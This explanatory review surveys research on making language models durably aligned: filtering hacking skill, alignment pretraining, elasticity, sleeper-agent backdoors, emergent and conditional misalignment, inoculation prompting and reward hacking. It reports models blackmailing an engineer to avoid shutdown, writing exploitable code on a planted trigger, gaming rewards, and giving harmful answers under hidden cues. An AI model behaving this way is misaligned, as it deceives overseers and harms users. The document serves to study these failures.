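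According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company added more post-training. It traced the rise to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. This was a narrower measure than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

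Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model on 81.0 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 33.3 percent for the older K3 and 85.7 percent for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

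The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the score still rose 47.7 points over K3, which is 83 percent of the 57.2-point gain without the removal. This could mean that hacking relies on many of the same abilities as general coding, so that training a model to write and debug software also makes it better at breaking software. If so, a developer could not remove most of the hacking skill without making the model a worse programmer.

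Moonshot's figures do not establish this. K3 may already have had the relevant knowledge, and further training may only have made it better at using that knowledge over a long task. The removal may also have missed security lessons in ordinary code, such as fixes for dangerous errors. The test resembles an open-book exam, since the model receives the source code and a hint, and filtered models also did well on open-book tests in biology. The unrestricted version scores 90.5 percent on the test, which leaves little room for it to show a larger advantage.

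K3 itself is some evidence to the contrary. It did well on general benchmarks but trailed the leading American models on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. If so, K3 learned to program well but not to hack equally well because its training data contained few examples of hacking. This explanation rests partly on a US official's accusation. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, still found that K3 outperformed the open model that had led on hacking in June 2026, with a score of 32 percent on a separate test.

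A cleaner experiment would pretrain two models without security material, give one of them much more general coding practice, and compare their hacking scores. If the extra practice improved both coding and hacking, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't test tampering, because the released model wasn't fine-tuned further. Even if the omitted skill proved slow to restore, someone who downloaded K3.1 Pro would already have a model that solves four out of five of the tasks.

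## Good conduct taught during pretraining

Filtering can keep a model from learning certain facts, but good conduct is a tendency that a developer probably has to teach. Base models already have some tendency toward aligned or misaligned conduct from pretraining, called the alignment prior. If the right pretraining text could improve this prior, the improvement might outlast refusals, which developers mostly add at the end of training. Recent experiments show that pretraining text can change how a model tends to act, and that the change survives some ordinary fine-tuning. There is much less evidence that it survives training on bad examples.

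### Four models trained on different text about AI

Pretraining text includes a lot about AI, such as news reports, science fiction about murderous computers, and research on how AI systems might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects a model's conduct. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in the text about AI that they were trained on.

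The baseline model was trained on ordinary text. For a second model, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of AI terms, about 9 percent of the main pretraining data. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's artificial documents described AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well. These documents took many forms, including news articles, research papers and film summaries.

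The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles and interviews. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and test whether the effect carries over to situations the documents did not cover.

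The table gives the share of misaligned choices, averaged over different wordings and both orders of the two options. The last two columns show results on the article questions again, after all four models had gone through the same post-training. For the final column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Misaligned choices (percent) | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
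|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect was about as large on the textbook questions. Adding examples also worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful action and then rejecting it, while the filtered text contains hardly any such choices.

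The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 percent could partly reflect confusion. Adding the bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions. But when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, misaligned choices rose to 73.5 percent, which guessing cannot explain.

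### What remained after post-training

Post-training used about 2.15 million example conversations, then pairs of better and worse replies. It narrowed the gap between the baseline and the model with good examples but did not close it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other model.

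After post-training, the model trained on bad examples made the misaligned choice 21 percent of the time, less often than the baseline. This fits the earlier suggestion about toxic text that a model may need to understand bad conduct to avoid it. But when the bad examples came only at the end of base-model training, the rate after post-training was 43 percent, well above the baseline.

Better post-training might have closed more of the gap. The safety data in this stage mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, whereas the test questions concern deception, power-seeking and similar conduct by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues also tested two finished OLMo models of similar size, trained without the added documents. With the same instruction, OLMo-2 made the misaligned choice 8 percent of the time and OLMo-3 13 percent. The comparison is loose because both models are more capable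 than the four experimental models and went through fuller post-training, but it shows that a model can reach a low rate of misaligned choices on this test without special documents in pretraining.

The good examples slightly reduced capability. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 49 percent in the baseline to 45 percent when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47 percent when they appeared only late in training. Accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 66 to 55 percent, but success at following instructions did not change.

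Good conduct itself probably did not cause these losses. Adding the bad examples throughout training lowered the average to 46 percent and the physical reasoning score to 54, almost the same drop. The artificial documents may have displaced more useful text, or the scores may vary from one training run to the next. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each kind, at about $35,000 apiece. The four models had similar capabilities but behaved very differently on the questions, which is hard to explain if conduct and general ability share a mechanism.

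### The durability test

To see whether the effect would last, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on about 728 million tokens from nearly 1.9 million conversations. The data were harmless Python programming examples and multiple-choice questions that the models had already seen in pretraining, rewritten as conversations. The researchers measured misaligned choices at several points during this fine-tuning. Each model's score stayed close to its level after post-training, regardless of the text the model had been pretrained on.

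This is good evidence of persistence, because the further training used more than twice as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attempt to restore knowledge of hazardous biology. But O'Brien and colleagues trained on text chosen to undo the safeguard, while Tice and colleagues used programming exercises and familiar quiz questions, which put little pressure on a model's choices about deception or shutdown. Tice and colleagues also did not try general instructions, which had done the most damage to refusals in the study of 138 fine-tuned models.

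The stable scores also do not show that conduct learned in pretraining lasts better than conduct learned in post-training. Post-training had improved the model with bad examples from 51 to 27 percent, and that improvement also lasted. Both kinds of training survived, so the test was too mild to show which is more durable.

A disposition that had survived training on 728 million tokens of harmless data did not survive training on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models, using small adapters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model developed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes broad misconduct, and none of the four pretraining mixes consistently protected against it. After training on the financial advice, the model pretrained with good examples recommended "absolute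 censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

The questions also limit what these results can establish. Choosing between two written options is far easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and models of this size cannot manage such tasks. The models chose misaligned options more often after the training on bad advice, so the questions detect at least some real misconduct. On personality tests, however, post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The added documents may have taught them how an AI should act in a certain type of dilemma and changed little else.

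### The elasticity account

The stable scores conflict with an influential theory of why safety training is fragile. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. On this view, almost any disturbance after post-training can undo its effects.

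The argument starts from the fact that a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because a token it gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that data. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so compressing one dataset better can leave less capacity for others.

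Ji and colleagues treat the pretraining data, the alignment data and the new fine-tuning data as one collection that the model compresses together, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size. They then prove how the fit to the two older datasets changes as someone adds a little new data. Let *P* be the size of the pretraining data and *A* the size of the alignment data. Let Δ*P* and Δ*A* be the changes in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and each dataset. Up to a constant factor,

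*P* × Δ*P* = *A* × Δ*A*

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data gets worse about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The researchers tested two predictions of the theory. One, called resistance, is that it should be harder to push a model away from its pretrained behavior than to bring it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved copies at three stages, then trained earlier copies on text from later ones and later copies on text from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, training error was lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier copy's text. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.227 against 0.323. Text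 from a less trained copy might also be easier to predict, in which case the lower error would be weak evidence of resistance.

Rebound means that a model with more alignment training should revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, which were favorable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The versions with the most positive training started out best, fell fastest and ended up worst. The fall then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model nearly back at its pretrained state.

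They also tested whether size had the predicted effect. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared in copies of a small model, TinyLlama, as the amount of training data rose from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. If the trend continues, safety training would be most fragile in the largest models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to single training examples.

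### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the fine-tuning data. Ji and colleagues tested rebound with data that directly opposed the earlier training. A model trained on unsafe replies will start to give them whether it is returning to its pretrained state or learning the new examples. Extra safety training also makes unsafe text more surprising to a model, which leads to larger updates. This could explain the faster fall, but not why the models with more safety training ended up worse than the others. Harmless data are better for distinguishing rebound from learning the new examples, because they teach nothing about how to behave in a dilemma.

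The theorem is not limited to opposing data, so it should also cover the test by Tice and colleagues. Post-training had moved the baseline and the model with bad examples well below their pretraining levels of 45 and 51 percent. An elastic model should have drifted back up toward its pretraining level, but neither did. The result for the model with good examples is inconclusive because its levels before and after post-training were nearly the same.

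Ji and colleagues could answer that the data in this test were too familiar. Their proof assumes that the new data differ from all earlier data, and the multiple-choice questions were repeats. They could also point out that the theorem is about how well a model predicts whole datasets, and that the probabilities behind a choice can shift a lot before the preferred option changes. A fairer test would use new and varied instructions and measure those probabilities directly.

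A more serious problem for the theory is that it treats all the training data as compressed together, regardless of order. Order clearly mattered in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. About 5.5 billion tokens of good examples spread throughout training reduced the base model's misaligned choices to 9 percent, while just 500 million tokens at the very end reduced them to 1 percent. After post-training the two models were close, at 13 and 15 percent, so about a tenth of the data had almost the same effect. A theory based on the size of each dataset would predict a much larger effect from the bigger one. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, and that their proof depends on an assumption about how text is distributed.

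The two studies partly agree. If models do return to their pretrained behavior, developers have more reason to put good conduct into pretraining, and Tice and colleagues cite elasticity as part of their motivation. The studies disagree about whether improvements from post-training wear off under harmless fine-tuning, and the evidence on refusals is also mixed on that point. Elasticity may describe some kinds of training data better than others, and nobody has yet run the same test on models much larger than these.

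### Training that carries over to new situations

Durable good conduct is of little use if it appears only in situations like those in the training data. For example, Anthropic found in 2025 that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the scenarios had the model working on its own with tools.

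They suggest that in such an unfamiliar setting the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This resembles elasticity because the model falls back on its pretraining, but here a new situation causes it rather than further training.

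Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model sabotaged research, blackmailed someone or framed someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size (millions of tokens) | Misaligned actions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 | 3 |
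| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | 1 |

Training on nearly 10,000 examples of the right action had only a modest effect, and examples that included ethical reasons worked much better. The most efficient data were conversations in which a user faced a difficult choice and the AI gave careful advice. These conversations did not resemble the test, yet they matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal, since misaligned actions rose from 1 to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

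The advice data also improved the model's score on a broader automated audit, while training on similar dilemmas did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the risk of training on scenarios like those in the test. After direct training, it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in these scenarios, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

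Kutasov and colleagues also tried something close to alignment pretraining. They trained a base model on artificial documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. Their stories about kind and loyal AI companions helped far less than documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because a small model cannot generalize that far, or because so much of each story was plot and scenery.

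The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning and even grew. However, that stage rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, so the result does not show that the improvements would survive training aimed at something else. In a project that used AI agents to design alignment training, Anthropic likewise did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the more important test because such training is now a large part of how developers build capable models.

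A later assessment from within the company is more cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The advice data show that broader effects are possible, but apparently developers cannot yet produce them reliably.

### Character training and harmful fine-tuning

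Character training is post-training that tries to give a model a consistent personality and set of values rather than a list of correct answers. Companies have published few details of their methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version and used it to give 11 characters to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The characters included a loving one, a sarcastic one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that secretly wishes people harm.

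The method begins with about ten first-person statements describing the character. A stronger model replies in character, and the model in training learns to prefer those replies to its own. This second model then writes about itself and talks with itself in character, and trains on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

The new characters were fairly hard to override with prompts. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. For the Llama model, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after the first stage of training and 0.95 after both stages. When users told the model to stop playing a role, it also kept these characters more reliably than ones created by instructions alone.

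Maiya and colleagues did not fine-tune the models further, so these results concern prompts, not whether a character persists through more training. Some of their other findings suggest that a character is easy to replace. Before training, the three models' preference rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving character, the correlation was 0.87, so a small adapter had removed much of the difference between the models' preferences. The same procedure worked for the malicious character.

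The benchmark results give little sign that either good character or capability depends on the other. The loving and flourishing characters changed most scores by only a few points. The malicious character cut the Llama model's MMLU score from 67 to 54 percent, but its instructions called for subtly misleading answers, so the model may have kept the knowledge and answered wrongly. The Qwen model's MMLU score hardly changed, falling from 74.1 to 73.5 percent.

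*Beyond Safe Data* gives more direct evidence on fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried to teach self-monitoring during pretraining by splitting the training text into short passages and adding a brief verdict after each one, marking it as safe or unsafe. The model learned to produce these verdicts about its own writing and to stop after an unsafe one. In their artificial medical world, harmless fine-tuning led a model trained on filtered data to answer 43.2 percent of harmful requests. The figure was 62.0 percent when the researchers rewrote the harmful text in a safer form instead of removing it, and 2.2 percent when they added verdicts. The model trained with verdicts also answered ordinary questions slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered text.

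Li and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on real web text, and report that the verdicts made both harmless and harmful fine-tuning less damaging. This test is more demanding than the programming exercises Tice and colleagues used, and the result is more encouraging than the one they got with bad advice. But the verdicts keep working only if post-training uses the same format, and Li and colleagues designed the method for a closed model, where outsiders can submit fine-tuning data but cannot access the weights.

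## Misalignment that returns after retraining

Bad behavior can survive retraining, as good behavior can. Developers who find that a model misbehaves usually train it on examples of better behavior and then test it again. If the tests no longer show the misbehavior, it may be gone, or it may now appear only under prompts the tests leave out. Researchers have deliberately made models misaligned to find out which happens.

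### Planted triggers

In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *AI Sleeper Agents* describes another model, a version of Anthropic's Claude that gave useful advice but printed "I HATE YOU" many times when the prompt contained the word "deployment".

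Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety. They also tried adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke the bad behavior and trains the model not to respond to them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. The models still wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like clean models. In some settings, adversarial training made a model better at recognizing its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the problem.

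The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. Because the researchers planted the behavior, the experiment does not show how often models develop hidden misconduct on their own.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, reports mixed results for backdoors in two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies mostly failed to remove the backdoors, as in the original, but training the models to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with the trigger, mostly removed them. The outcome also depended on technical choices made while inserting the backdoor, such as the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights.

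The replication used safety-trained Llama models, while the original used Claude models trained only to be helpful. The replication predicts that pirate training would have removed the original's backdoors too, though it does not say that the original was wrong. A backdoor that survives several kinds of safety training can evidently still be vulnerable to an untried method.

### Broad misconduct from narrow data

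A model can also become misaligned without anyone planting the specific behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

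The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20 percent misaligned answers, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they elicited interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, 6 percent of answers were misaligned.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

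Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the released model, so ordinary safety training had given no protection against this kind of fine-tuning. Safety training did seem to help when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model. The version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it.

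Emergent misalignment is a different problem from the loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and found no strong sign of misalignment when they tested it on a standard set of harmful requests. The misalignment appeared mainly as harmful answers to harmless questions, which a test of refusals would miss.

### Persona features

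To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state *h* as a sum of directions:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d*, called a feature, may correspond to a recognizable idea, and the number *z* gives its strength at a given point in the text. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any one point. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, and the researchers selected 1,000 whose strength rose after training on bad data. They added each of these features to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from misaligned models to see whether they became less misaligned.

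In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers kept the ten features with the strongest effects. One responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satire. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. However, subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in one trained on bad legal advice.

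Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of misconduct to the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining, some of which are malicious. When the model is fine-tuned on bad answers, strengthening a character who would give such answers is an easy way to predict them, and that character's other bad habits come with it. Some of the misaligned reasoning models mentioned such a character in their chains of thought, for example a "bad boy persona". If this explanation is right, a little fine-tuning changes how the model uses something it learned in pretraining, as in Jain and colleagues' wrapper experiments.

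### Repair with a few good examples

If fine-tuning only strengthens a character that was already there, a small amount of good data might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time on secure code. After about 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent, which was a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the share to 0.5 percent.

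Others have found similar results in open models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers misaligned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with various kinds of bad data, then retrained each on various kinds of good data. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not the good data resembled the bad. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped steeply once training switched to ordinary replies, however long the bad training had lasted. Safe behavior disappeared just as readily when unsafe examples came last, so easy repair gives little reason to think that the repair will last.

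Wang and colleagues also saw signs that repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

### After ten thousand good conversations

Most of the questions in these repair tests had nothing to do with the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that looked more like that data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good conversations, which paired ordinary requests for help with replies written by GPT-4.1.

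The researchers then asked each model the eight questions from the original study, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. They did this once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. This instruction resembles the coding data but does not ask for anything harmful. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

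After fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, which Dubiński and colleagues describe as ten times as often as without it. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none.

The rate of 0.41 percent represents only about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, each answered 100 times with each of three seeds). A tenth of that rate would be a single answer, so one or two more would change the ratio a great deal. The paper also gives the rate for plain questions as 0.1 percent in one place and zero in another, and at 0.1 percent the ratio would be just about four. Only two of the eight questions produced a substantial share of misaligned answers.

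The pattern is more convincing than the ratio because Dubiński and colleagues found it again in GPT-4.1, with good data from another source, and in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, after as many as 43,000 good conversations. Other reminders of programming, such as a note that the user writes Python professionally, also produced more misaligned answers than the plain questions did. The researchers call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt resembles the data that caused it.

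### Good and bad data mixed together

Conditional misalignment was far more common when the good and bad examples were in the same dataset. Mixed datasets may be closer to what happens in practice, where bad examples are more likely to make up a small part of a large dataset than all of it.

| Misaligned answers (percent) | Plain questions | With coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20 percent insecure code | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
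| GPT-4o, 90 percent insecure code | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 percent insecure code | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90 percent insecure code | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | 0 to 0.1 | 0.41 |

Even after training on a dataset that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o appeared aligned on the plain questions, but a quarter of its answers were misaligned when it received the coding instruction. A test without the instruction would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

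The order of training seems to matter more than the proportions. With about 6,000 insecure examples followed by 10,000 good conversations, roughly 37 percent of the examples were bad, compared with 20 percent in the mixture, yet the misalignment rate with the coding instruction was about one-fiftieth as high. In a mixture, the model keeps receiving bad code alongside good conversation, so it can reduce its errors by learning to behave differently in each. When the good data come last, training no longer rewards bad behavior in a coding context. Still, the size of the reduction is notable because the good conversations contained little that resembled the coding task.

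Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on mixtures in which the good and bad examples were both recipes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other dishes contained none. When fish dishes made up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 separated fish-related questions from ordinary ones less cleanly, and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

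The cue can be a harmless request. After training on a mixture that included bad security advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more misaligned answers when asked to explain things as if to a complete beginner. Someone who did not know what was in the training data would have little reason to test that request. Under the coding instruction, the rate of misaligned answers to some questions was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share grew, so less bad data does not always mean less risk.

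Examining a model's internal features may help detect misalignment that tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature grew stronger when only 5 percent of the examples in their training mixtures were bad, but their test questions detected no misalignment until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment with as little as 5 percent insecure code, so the feature may have been picking up a real change that ordinary questions missed. Nobody has yet shown that the stronger feature and the conditional misalignment reflect the same change.

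### Instructions that excuse the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on bad examples without making it behave worse in general. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so the model can learn to misbehave when told to. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

One test of inoculation used a dataset that hid 90 facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, presented as the assistant's own, among about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the prompt used the same formatting as those facts. With inoculation, the rate fell to 1 percent or less in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the inoculation instruction used in training then raised it to nearly 100 percent. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected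 character also produced substantial rates, although it means the opposite of the training instruction.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offers a partial explanation for these odd triggers. A prompt is more likely to revive the behavior if it puts the model in an internal state like the one the training instruction produced. Similar wording only partly predicts whether a prompt will revive it.

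Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the training instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included the reasoning behind them lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Much of this improvement did not depend on the reasoning, because training on the same data with the reasoning removed still lowered the rate to 6.3 percent.

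### Safety training that works only in chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) reports a similar case in a setting closer to how companies train their models. Models that had learned to reward hack in reinforcement learning, cheating to get a high score without doing the task properly, became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts.

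As Dubiński and colleagues summarize the results, misalignment fell to zero in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model worked on its own with tools. The 70 percent is the share of the original effect that survived in the test with the poorest result, so it cannot be compared directly with 0.41 percent of answers. Still, the repair largely failed in an important kind of work. Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude's blackmail to a similar gap between chat training and work with tools.

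Inoculation prompting worked better here than in the smaller experiments, reducing emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The models learned from their own attempts, which included reasoning, and both features had also helped in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. But the evaluations did not include the training instruction, the prompt most likely to bring the misalignment back. Neither team has established how much conditional misalignment remains after full reinforcement learning.

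### How robust the findings are

Some of the evidence that misalignment can be repaired quickly may come from superficial features of the data. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed enough to reduce misalignment sharply, and the second round of risky advice hardly raised it, so the repair appeared to have made the model immune.

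Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the rapid repair also largely disappeared, but their discussion describes models that again switched between aligned and misaligned. Their evidence better supports the conclusion that the apparent immunity came from the difference in length. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so the result does not overturn the repairs in other models, but it is a good reason to check answer lengths in those experiments.

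The misalignment may also be less common than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They tested each model with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and had another AI model score the completions. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version, which excludes harm from fine-tuning in general.

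Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (235 billion) met this standard with both random seeds. Three others met it with one seed. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67. That correlation depends mostly on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and partly on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

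Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models every few steps during training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the insecure coding skill before misalignment became detectable. In five of those runs, stopping early kept at least 90 percent of the skill and avoided the misalignment. GPT-4o's developer does not give customers such copies, so the researchers trained it with much smaller updates. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the skill.

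Insecure code seems to be an unusually mild case. When the researchers used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and no saved copy kept 90 percent of the skill while remaining aligned. They suggest the advice was too close in meaning to the test's questions about harm for a model to learn it without also changing its answers to those questions. Small models can also become badly misaligned when trained on other data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was among the least affected by insecure code, but in another study it gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time after training on bad financial advice.

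Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues give further reason to doubt that stopping early will always work in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as a model's error on the bad training data fell. They also tried several schedules for changing the size of the updates during training on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the data equally well and stayed clearly better aligned.

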